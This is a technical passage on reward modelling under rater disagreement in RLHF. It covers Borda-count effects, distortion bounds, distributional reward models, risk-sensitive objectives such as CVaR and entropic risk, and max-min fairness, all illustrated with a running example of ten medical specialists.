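Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the Borda count averages a reply's percentile among each rater's own scores, so a strong objection counts for little more than a mild one. In their college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant has the higher mean utility but the lower Borda count. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the mean utilities from such comparisons. The mean-utility and Borda orders agree if raters' deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, but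 this condition fails when one reply divides the raters and another does not. Underweighting extreme views also has a benefit, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

The Borda count can also favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. If six specialists on a different panel rank the replies A, C, B and four rank them C, B, A, then A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. C wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of those with B, an average of 70 percent, so C comes first. But if B makes up less than a fifth of the replies in the comparison pool, A comes first, so adding paraphrases of an unpopular reply can change the winner. The six could also make A win by falsely ranking C last.

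*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to DPO. Real reward models can do worse than the theorem implies, because they score every reply with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where every rater prefers one reply to another, but a model that is linear in fixed features ranks them in the opposite order.

### What majority-vote labels remove

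Many developers replace the raters' separate choices with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the panel of six and four, A wins both of its contests, so using majority labels moves first place from C back to A.

The labels also erase the size of each majority. A vote of six to four and a vote of ten to nil both become "A wins". If A wins every labelled comparison with C, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. Regularisation or the end of training then limits the gap, rather than anything the raters expressed.

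Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement.

On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every annotator's label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66. The model became less confident overall, but it was still about as confident on divisive pairs as on agreed ones. Keeping all the labels is therefore not enough to preserve disagreement if the reward model still outputs a single score.

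A few labels per item don't show why a rater disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech, had three annotators label each post. It acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from one person misreading the post.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Since the reward model ranks by Borda count, RLHF can fail to find the policy with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) bound how far short it can fall. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations of raters. In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and chooses between replies according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those utilities. A parameter, here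 called η, multiplies the differences in utility, so raters with a higher η choose the reply they prefer more consistently.

If each rater makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable. Take η = 5. Suppose 9.2 percent of raters value one special reply at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.04. The special reply has an average utility of 0.092, about two and a half times that of any other. But the minority's near-certain votes for it exactly offset the majority's slight lean against it, and every pair splits 50 to 50. With many replies to choose from, no method can find the special one except by luck. The general lower bound is

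(η / 2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is 2.5 at η = 5. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this figure, 6.4 at η = 5, and for large η it is at least about η. Nash learning from human feedback, a method related to the maximal lotteries of a later section, achieves the lower bound.

When a KL limit restricts how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three replies, a, b and c. Nearly all raters value c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. The data mostly compare a and b with c, and rarely with each other. The minority's strong preference for b over c gives b slightly more wins against c than a gets from the majority's weak liking for a, so b receives the higher reward. The starting model almost never writes c,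 and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. The policy can only choose between a and b, and it chooses b, which favours the minority even though nearly all raters value b least.

In the example, raters see c constantly, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without this mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the earlier paper, answers that question for RLHF with clipped rewards. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability in the preference data and its probability under the starting model. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to ηB, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant.

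The exponential loss is therefore more a problem with data collection than with RLHF itself. Developers can avoid much of it by asking raters to compare the starting model's own responses instead of reusing comparisons of another model's responses. But distortion accounts only for average utility. In the specialists' original case, always sending reply A loses no average utility, whatever the two dissenters think of it.

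### What a second comparison adds

With one answer per rater, an even split between A and B looks the same whether the raters are indifferent and choose at random or half are firmly committed to each option. Asking each rater twice separates the two cases, because committed raters always repeat their answer and indifferent raters repeat it only half the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one rater's two answers. Persistent disagreement is

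τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])²

This is the covariance of the two answers. It also equals twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves. In all three panels below, A wins 80 percent of single comparisons and two different raters disagree 32 percent of the time.

| Panel | A both times | One of each | B both times | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
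| Everyone picks A with probability 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0 |
| Eight pick A with probability 0.9, two with probability 0.4 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Eight always pick A, two always pick B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.64 |

The formula assumes that, given a rater's settled view, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more committed to that view than they are.

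Estimating τ for one pair of replies can also take a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues' general bound requires about 1,560 repeated pairs of answers and 6,230 single ones to guarantee an error below 0.15 with 95 percent confidence. Their simulations used 512 single answers and at most 64 repeats, but only to distinguish clearly separated cases. A panel of ten raters cannot supply even the smaller amount of data for a single prompt.

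Repeats also leave an ambiguity if the form offers only A and B, because a specialist who thinks the two treatments equally good must pick one. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers need a "no preference" option to measure how common such ties are, as well as repeats to measure τ.

Asking the same rater several questions can also reveal disagreement. Suppose five specialists rank the replies A, C, B and five rank them B, C, A. The panel splits evenly on every pair, just as ten indifferent specialists would. But a specialist in the divided panel who prefers A to C always prefers C to B, whereas an indifferent specialist's two answers are unrelated. Asking each specialist for the best of the three replies would also work, because nobody in the divided panel would pick C, while a third of indifferent specialists would.

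Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a general argument that one comparison per rater cannot identify how preferences vary among raters. Suppose each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and half the raters have weights exactly opposite to the other half's. If the first half prefers y to z with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in their rewards for the two replies, the second half does so with probability σ(−d). These probabilities add up to 1, so every comparison splits evenly however strong the preferences are. They also show that one best-of-three choice per rater can identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited raters and enough variety in the replies.

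Ge and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, two comparisons per rater identify the full distribution of raters' utilities. Utilities must again be weighted sums of features, and every rater's vector of weights must have the same length. Developers must be able to find pairs of replies that differ in any chosen direction in feature space, and they must have a large population of raters to sample. Under these conditions, one comparison per rater identifies the mean utility of every reply but not the variance. A single graded question, which asks whether a rater strongly prefers one reply, also identifies the full distribution.

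Their result for the mean is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that comparisons cannot always recover it, because the two rest on different assumptions. Fixing the length of the weights limits how much more strongly one rater can feel than another, and the linear form lets comparisons on some prompts supply information about others. Nobody has shown that expert judgments of medical advice satisfy these assumptions.

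Without that structure, estimating the mean requires repeated comparisons by the same rater. Suppose the majority specialists score A at 8, and each specialist compares A with C according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own scores. A majority specialist picks A 73 percent of the time, and a minority specialist almost never does. Across all the specialists, A wins 59 percent of the comparisons, although C's mean score is 0.4 higher.

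In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) correct for this by estimating each rater's difference in utility before averaging. One of their estimators converts W wins in d comparisons into H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two mean utilities, and that no method can improve on this rate.

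The constants can still be large when some raters have strong preferences. In the specialists' case, this estimator would put C first only after each specialist had compared the same two replies 33 times, however many specialists took part. For comparison, a January 2024 dataset from the chatbot-ranking site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Asking every specialist to score each reply takes one question per reply, but it relies on them using the scale in the same way.

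### How distributional reward models are fitted

Once the data contain disagreement, the reward model needs an output that can represent it. The simplest option is a pair of outputs, a mean m and a standard deviation s, which describe a normal distribution of scores for each response. For a comparison in which y beat z, Siththaranjan and colleagues minimise

−log Φ( (m_y − m_z) / √(s_y² + s_z²) )

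where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Φ gives the probability that a score drawn from y's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from z's.

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding coarse labels of response quality. Assuming a normal distribution is another limitation. A normal distribution with reply A's mean of 8.2 and standard deviation of 3.6 gives a score of 1 or lower a probability of about 2 percent, but two specialists in ten scored the reply 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* found that human scores often form separate clusters, as they do here.

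A categorical model instead assigns a probability to each score level, so it can represent both of reply A's peaks. With direct ratings, developers can train it to match the share of raters who chose each level, as Zhang and colleagues did with five-point scores. With comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the probability that one reply is preferred to the other by adding up the probabilities of all pairs of levels in which it scores higher, counting ties as half.

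That calculation also assumes the two scores are independent. The specialists' scores are not, because those who dislike A are the ones who like B. With independent draws from the true distributions, A would beat B 72 percent of the time rather than 80, so a categorical model fitted to the comparisons has to learn distributions that differ from the true ones. Zhang and colleagues allow for correlation in their mean-and-variance model, but they base it on the share of ties, so the correlation can never be negative.

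*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) applies quantile regression to reward models. This method estimates the score below which a chosen fraction q of ratings fall. In its standard form, the penalty is q times the error when the estimate is too low and 1 − q times the error when it is too high. For reply A at q = 0.1, the total penalty over the ten scores is 8 × 0.1 × 9 = 7.2 for an estimate of 1 and 2 × 0.9 × 9 = 16.2 for an estimate of 10. The model therefore learns to predict 1, the minority's score. Fitting several values of q approximates the distribution without assuming its shape.

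Reward models that predict a distribution of scores detect disagreement modestly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models could identify pairs of responses that divided annotators, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. On HelpSteer2, single-score models got 0.48 to 0.49, their mean-and-variance model got 0.58, and their five-level classifier got 0.65. The classifier was slightly less accurate than the best single-score model at predicting which response annotators preferred, at 65.9 percent against 68.3 percent.

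Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a different test on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in utility that the response explained. For the mean-and-variance model, this was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure reflects the conflict between the two criteria, even though the model was not given the instruction each rater had followed.

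### Whether the same experts object each time

None of the distributions above records who gave the low scores. Other models do:

| Reward model | Output for each response | Keeps rater identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One score | No |
| Mean and variance | Centre and width of a normal distribution | No |
| Categorical | Probability of each score level | No |
| Quantile | Scores at chosen percentiles | No |
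| One per cluster | A score for each cluster of raters | Only the cluster |
| One per rater | A score for each rater | Yes |

Training a separate model for every rater takes a lot of data from each one, so developers usually share most of the model. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, describes models that combine a shared representation of the text with a learned vector or a separate output for each annotator. *PEBS* (2026) uses stable rater identifiers to learn a slope and an offset that convert a shared score to each rater's own scale, and pulls both towards the population's typical values. This handles differences in strictness well, but as long as the slopes are positive, the method ranks replies in the same order for every rater, so it cannot represent specialists who prefer opposite treatments. If developers have no group labels, they can infer clusters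 from each rater's choices by expectation-maximisation, which the section on max-min fairness covers.

A joint distribution of scores records which scores came from the same person, while a separate distribution for each response, called a marginal distribution, does not. Suppose the ten specialists judge one reply to each of five prompts, and every reply gets eight 10s and two 1s. If each specialist gives a 1 exactly once, all ten give the policy an average of 8.2. If the same two specialists give the 1s every time, those two average 1 and the other eight average 10. The five marginal distributions are identical in both cases, but for a max-min objective that treats each specialist as a group, the lowest group average is 8.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

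The same problem arises with a single prompt when the policy mixes replies. If it sends A half the time and B the other half, the eight majority specialists average 6 and the two in the minority average 5.5. But the same scores for each reply could come from a different grouping of specialists, in which six score A at 10 and B at 2, two score both at 10, and two score A at 1 and B at 2. Under the same policy, the last two average 1.5, and no mix of A and B can give them more than 2.

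Response-level objectives, such as applying CVaR to each reply's scores, need only the marginal distributions. Max-min and Nash objectives over groups need each group's scores for the same set of replies, so developers must record at least which group every rater belongs to. A proportional policy requires knowing which reply each rater likes best, which the marginal distributions don't show either. For example, two specialists prefer B and eight prefer A in the original case, while in the rearranged case two prefer B, six prefer A and two like both equally.

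## Risk-sensitive objectives

Risk-sensitive objectives depend on how outcomes vary as well as on their average, and most give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Researchers have applied the same few formulas to language models in at least four ways, which differ in which source of variation they treat as risk.

| Risk over | What a low score means |
|---|---|
| Raters of one response | Someone objects to the response |
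| Responses sampled from the policy | The policy sometimes writes something bad |
| Reward models in an ensemble | The estimated reward may be too high |
| Scoring criteria | The response falls short on one quality, such as completeness |

Only the spread across raters is expert disagreement. The other kinds of risk would exist even if every expert agreed.

### Four formulas for the spread of raters' scores

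Let R again be the score that a randomly chosen rater gives to a response. Each formula turns the distribution of R into one number.

The lower quantile at level α is the score that marks off the lowest α share of ratings. For reply A, it is 1 at any α up to 0.2 and 10 at any higher α. It does not depend on how low the scores below it are, so at α = 0.25 the two dissenting specialists could lower their scores from 1 to 0 without changing the quantile.

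Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the lowest α share of scores. At α = 0.5, reply A's five lowest scores are 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10, so its CVaR is 6.4. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that suits training:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − R, 0) ] }

The best η is the lower quantile. For reply A at α = 0.5, η = 10 gives 10 − 2 × (0.2 × 9) = 6.4. Training can adjust η by gradient steps, like any other parameter, without sorting the scores.

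The variance-penalized objective is m − λs², where m is the mean score, s is the standard deviation and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Entropic risk is

−τ · log E[ exp(−R/τ) ]

Hahami and colleagues derive entropic risk by imagining an opponent who shifts probability towards low scores to minimize the average score plus τ times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. For reply A at τ = 5, the opponent raises the dissenters' weight from 20 to 60 percent. That lowers the average to 4.6, and the KL term adds 1.9, which gives 6.5. As τ grows, the opponent shifts less probability and the result approaches the mean. As τ approaches 0, the KL term vanishes and the result approaches the minimum score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, entropic risk equals the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

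| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Lower quantile, α = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 6.4 | 2 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 7.75 | 2 | 7 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 5 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 7 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 10 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 7 |

For α above 0.2, reply A's CVaR is 10 − 1.8/α. This equals 7 at α = 0.6, so CVaR ranks the compromise reply C above A when α is below 0.6, and A above C when α is higher. Entropic risk ranks C higher when τ is below about 6.7 and A higher when τ is above it. With either measure, two strong objections out of ten can be enough to rank C above A, the majority's favourite, whereas expected reward ranks A higher.

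The variance penalty is the least suitable of the four for raters' scores, because it penalises unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Suppose eight specialists score one reply at 7 and two score it at 2, while eight score another reply at 5 and two score it at 10. Both replies have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, so they receive the same penalised score. CVaR at α = 0.2 gives the first reply 2 and the second 5. If λ is above 0.25, the second reply's penalised score would rise if its two enthusiasts lowered their scores from 10 to 5.

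Hahami and colleagues also note that the penalty can push a response below the lowest score it received. At λ = 1, for example, reply A gets −4.8. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles of reward models, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. That shape matters more for human raters, since *Diffusion Reward Models* found that their disagreement is often polarised.

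### Objections count, endorsements do not

A risk measure applied to each response's scores still produces one number per response. It is therefore a response-level objective, and a weak KL penalty lets the policy concentrate on the response with the highest number, as it does with expected reward. With CVaR at α = 0.5, equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy sends C to 64 percent of patients, A to 35 percent and B to fewer than 1 percent. At β = 0.1, C's share rises to 99.8 percent. Chua and colleagues argue more generally that a method designed for diverse preferences stops being plural if it ends by selecting one of several acceptable answers as its target.

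In the specialists' case this concentration may be harmless, since all ten can accept C. In the harder version, where C is unavailable, CVaR at α = 0.2 picks B, because B's 2 beats A's 1. The two specialists prefer B, but their high scores for it don't affect the choice. The majority's low scores make up B's entire lower tail, so B's CVaR is 2 at every α up to 0.8, whether the minority scores B at 10 or at 3. B wins only because the majority dislikes B slightly less than the minority dislikes A. If the majority scored B at 0, A would win.

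B also loses its lead once α passes 0.225, because A's CVaR then exceeds 2 and the best policy again gives A to everyone. Entropic risk makes the same switch at a τ of about 0.72. Neither objective has a setting at which some patients receive A and others B, except for any mixture the KL penalty retains from the starting model.

The extra weight on low scores also makes the objective easier to manipulate. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, note that CVaR can multiply the weight of an outcome in the lower tail by as much as 1/α. They study an agent that learns from comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped, and bound how far its performance falls short of the best policy's. In their bound, the main term for ordinary noise is proportional to 1/√α, and the term for flipped labels is proportional to 1/α. Lowering α from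 1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the noise term by about 2.2 and the flipped-label term by 5.

CVaR gives extra weight to the lowest outcomes, whether they are the returns of an agent's trajectories or raters' scores. At α = 0.5, honest scores give C a CVaR of 7 and A a CVaR of 6.4. If one specialist in the majority falsely scores C at 0, C's CVaR falls by 1.4 to 5.6, and A wins. The same false score lowers C's mean by only 0.7.

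Hahami and colleagues also derive a risk-seeking formula, τ · log E[exp(R/τ)], which moves from the mean reward to the maximum as τ shrinks. They prefer the pessimistic version because they want to stop policies from exploiting a reward model's errors, but the risk-seeking version is better at preserving endorsements. At τ = 1 it gives A 9.8, B 8.4 and C 7, so B, the minority's favourite, moves above C, the compromise, but stays below A.

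If developers also set τ equal to β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the average of exp(R/β) over raters. With equal starting probabilities and a small β, replies A and B then receive 80 and 20 percent, the same as the specialists' own split. The policy doesn't concentrate on one reply because the gap between the two replies' numbers shrinks in proportion to β. This result is fragile because it requires both groups to give their favourite the same top score. If the two minority specialists scored B at 9 instead of 10, B's share at β = 0.1 would drop to about one patient in 88,000.

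### Averaging over responses before measuring risk

CVaR can also be a policy-level objective. Developers first average each specialist's scores over the policy's responses, then average the lowest α share of these averages. This requires a record of which scores came from the same person or group.

In the case without reply C, let a be the share of patients who receive A. Each majority specialist's average rating is 2 + 8a, and each minority specialist's is 10 − 9a. At α = 0.2, the objective counts only the two specialists with the lowest averages. The best policy sends A to 47 percent of patients and B to 53 percent, which gives each of the ten specialists an average of about 5.8. Raising A's share would lower the minority's average, and reducing it would lower the majority's.

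| α | Response-level CVaR | Policy-level CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always B | 47% A, 53% B |
| 0.3 | Always A | 47% A, 53% B |
| 0.5 | Always A | Always A |

The policy-level version switches to A at α = 0.425. Below that level, the minority's endorsement of B counts, because sending B raises the averages of the specialists who would otherwise be worst off. At α = 0.2, this version gives the same result as the max-min objective in the next section.

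When reply C is available, both versions choose C below α = 0.6 and A above it. The order of averaging therefore matters most when no single reply satisfies everyone.

Neither order is always better. If both treatments are valid, the policy-level mixture at least recommends each of them to some patients. If the two specialists have noticed that treatment X is dangerous, the mixture still recommends it to nearly half the patients, whereas response-level CVaR at α = 0.2 recommends it to none. Policy-level averaging also lets a specialist's gains on one prompt offset losses on another, which may be fair to the specialist but doesn't help the patient who asked the second question.

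### Tests on raters' scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the lower quantile on reward models trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used pairs of responses, one harmful and one safe, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
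|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The two rows for the categorical model differ only in the ranking rule, so they isolate the effect of risk aversion. Risk aversion cut the error rate by more than half without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Training on the harmlessness comparisons alone lowered the error rate further, to 3.7 percent, but left the model no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

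This is good evidence that a low quantile can pick up an objection that the mean hides. However, the test ranked existing responses and did not train a policy. The disagreement was also unusually convenient, because the researchers knew in advance that the harmlessness raters' objections should prevail. They would not know which side should prevail if two schools of medicine disagreed.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies entropic risk to raters' scores without retraining the language model. It generates several candidate responses to a prompt and chooses among them. Its most successful version keeps the candidates whose entropic value is close to the best, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation. The baseline picks the candidate with the highest estimated mean.

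In tests with several human raters per response, the risk-averse choice raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the rating rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the average standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.65. On the 20% with the least disagreement, 80 of 100 comparisons with the baseline were ties. Zou and colleagues also report that CVaR rose from 6.73 to 7.62, but they average it over the worst tenth of prompts, not over the least satisfied raters.

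The rise in the average rating is surprising. Both rules chose from the same candidates, so a baseline using the true means would have had an average rating at least as high. Its estimates must have been wrong often enough to lower its average rating, and avoiding divisive candidates helped to avoid overrated ones. The experiment supports risk aversion as a correction for poor estimates, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from respecting raters' objections.

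Few developers have several human ratings for every candidate response. Zou and colleagues instead rewrite each response in several ways and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of this change correlated with human disagreement at 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for the mean score and the response's length. The measure is useful for finding prompts that deserve a closer look, but it can miss real objections, for example when raters differ over whether an answer is valid or complete and the rewrites leave the score unchanged.

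### Tests on sampled responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used CVaR over prompts and the policy's own responses. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They began by running PPO on every sampled response, then gradually dropped the high-scoring ones until each update used only the lowest-scoring share α. The gradual change matters because a policy trained only on failures early on has no successes to learn from.

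On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44. Results varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The improvement on two toxicity tasks was smaller but more consistent. Scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, on a scale where higher is less toxic.

Perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, worsened from 44.3 to 47.4. Increasing risk aversion by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

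Instead of training a separate model for each α, Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution when asking a question. They trained it at five levels and tested it at four levels in between, mostly with a model of only 70 million parameters. On a safety benchmark at α = 0.2, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only at that level and 5.57 for one trained at α = 0.9.

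These gains on difficult prompts are real, but they cannot come from a different ideal policy. Liu, Wu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward minus the KL penalty, r − β · log(π/π_ref). Under the expected-reward policy π* derived earlier, this quantity equals β · log Z(x) for every response to a prompt, so its CVaR equals its mean. No policy has a higher mean, and CVaR never exceeds the mean, so π* is optimal at every α, provided that the language model can represent it.

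The improvements must instead come from focusing limited training on the worst cases. If the reward is the mean of ten specialists' scores, a perfectly trained policy of this kind treats the two dissenters exactly as ordinary RLHF does.

### Tests on scoring criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, measure risk across the criteria in a scoring rubric. With an ordinary average, a medical answer that communicates well can make up for being incomplete. Their method standardises scores within a group of responses, as GRPO does, but separately for each criterion. It then combines a response's standardised scores Z_j with

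−(1/k) · log( average over criteria of exp(−k · Z_j) )

This is entropic risk with τ = 1/k. When k is small, it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance across criteria.

The researchers trained language models of three sizes on medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria, and had another language model judge whether a response met each one. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254, against 0.207 for GDPO, a method that standardises the criteria in the same way but averages them. Both figures are averages over five training runs, using each run's best point. By the end of training the gap had widened to 0.217 against 0.042 because GDPO's scores had collapsed.

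A simpler method, training on a single overall score from the judge, did nearly as well, peaking at 0.242, so most of the lead over GDPO does not depend on penalising variance. Montero and colleagues also chose k by its results on HealthBench rather than on separate data, which may make their method look better than it is.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained medical models on aggregated rubric scores and found that their overall HealthBench scores rose while their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's. It measured appropriateness with criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether a response clearly states an emergency referral. A language model graded the answers on both measures. RVPO's main result is an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more appropriate.

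None of this involves expert disagreement, since ten specialists could all agree that an answer is accurate but incomplete. But the same formula would work with specialists in place of criteria. For a group with one copy each of A, B and C, averaging the standardised scores gives A 0.62 and C about 0.2. With k = 1, A falls to −0.02 while C hardly changes, so C ranks first. Standardising would also remove differences in strictness between specialists, which a response-level CVaR on raw scores leaves in place.

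Montero and colleagues also randomised the judgments on one criterion and measured how much influence it gained. Taking the strict minimum, the most risk-averse option, gave the randomised criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times. They detected no loss of quality in either case. If the criteria were replaced by raters, a strict minimum would also give extra weight to a specialist whose ratings were erratic.

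### Disagreement, ignorance and bland answers

Pessimism is clearly justified when developers don't know how good a response is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models still gave widely different scores to a plain answer about who created Superman. In a simulated choice between three responses with noisy reward estimates, ordinary training had a 39 percent chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one. Accounting for the variance of each estimate reduced that chance to 0.15 percent.

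This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to disagreement. Eight scores of 10 and two of 1 show clearly what the specialists think of reply A. Lowering its rating for uncertainty treats a known difference of opinion as missing information. Banerjee and colleagues do this in some of their experiments, where they asked language models to represent a diverse population and give a wide range of scores where people would disagree, then used the width of that range as if it were measurement noise.

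The confusion can also hurt a minority in the opposite way. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, apply CVaR to rewards that are uncertain because people have compared some behaviours only a few times. In their illustration, the policy takes a longer route with many comparisons instead of a shorter route with few. A reply that recommends an unusual treatment could lose for the same reason, even if every specialist who saw it liked it.

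More data reduces ignorance but not disagreement, so the two need different penalties. Zou and colleagues derive a penalty from a lower bound on the mean, and its main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of raters n grows. This suits a developer who wants protection against ignorance. A developer who wants to respect objections needs a penalty that doesn't vanish as evidence accumulates, such as the one in CVaR or entropic risk.

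*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) handles uncertainty from limited data separately from disagreement between parties. To account for limited data, it estimates each party's preferences with a margin for error and assumes the worst case within that margin. It then combines the parties' welfare by taking the sum, the product or the welfare of the worst-off party. This explicit choice of formula determines how the method treats disagreement.

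Even with perfect information, risk aversion can favour bland answers. Suppose reply C is unavailable, but the policy can tell the patient to ask another doctor, and all ten specialists score that reply at 5. CVaR ranks this reply above A at any α below 0.36, although eight specialists score A at 10. Liu, Wu and colleagues warn that too much caution can reduce helpfulness and diversity in uses such as casual conversation or creative writing, and offer an adjustable α as a remedy.

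The experiments show little sign of this problem, but they barely test for it. The responses of Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse model were about as varied in wording as those of ordinary RLHF, but they could still have expressed the same safe opinion every time. Zou and colleagues' raters preferred the less divisive responses, so those responses were presumably not empty.

A risk measure depends only on the scores, so it gives the same value to a reply that explains both treatments and an evasive one that scores equally well. If the specialists scored the evasive reply at 3 instead of 5, CVaR would rank it above A only when α was below about 0.26. Whether training leads to useful compromises or to evasion therefore depends largely on how harshly the experts score evasion.

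## Max-min fairness across groups of raters

A max-min objective judges a policy by the group of raters that likes it least. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

min over g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_g is the reward model for group g, and the expectation averages over prompts and over the policy's responses. The minimum comes after that averaging, so this is a policy-level objective. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off.

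### The ten specialists as two groups

The eight majority specialists form one group and the two dissenters the other. If all three replies are available, the max-min policy always sends the compromise reply C, and both groups average 7. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A lowers the minority's average by 0.06 points, moving one from C to B lowers the majority's by 0.05, and no combination of the two raises both averages. The mean over all ten specialists falls from 8.2 to 7.0.

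Without reply C, max-min fairness lowers the mean more, from 8.2 to 5.8. The best policy is the same mixture that policy-level CVaR gives at α = 0.2. It sends A to 8/17 of patients (47 percent) and B to the other 9/17, and each group averages about 5.8. More than half of patients therefore get the reply that only two of the ten experts prefer. Compared with always sending A, the minority gains 9.5 points in total and the majority loses 34.

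Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so the split would be the same if 99 specialists disagreed with one. This is an advantage if the panel's proportions are an accident of recruitment, but hard to defend if they reflect how convincing other experts find the case for treatment Y.

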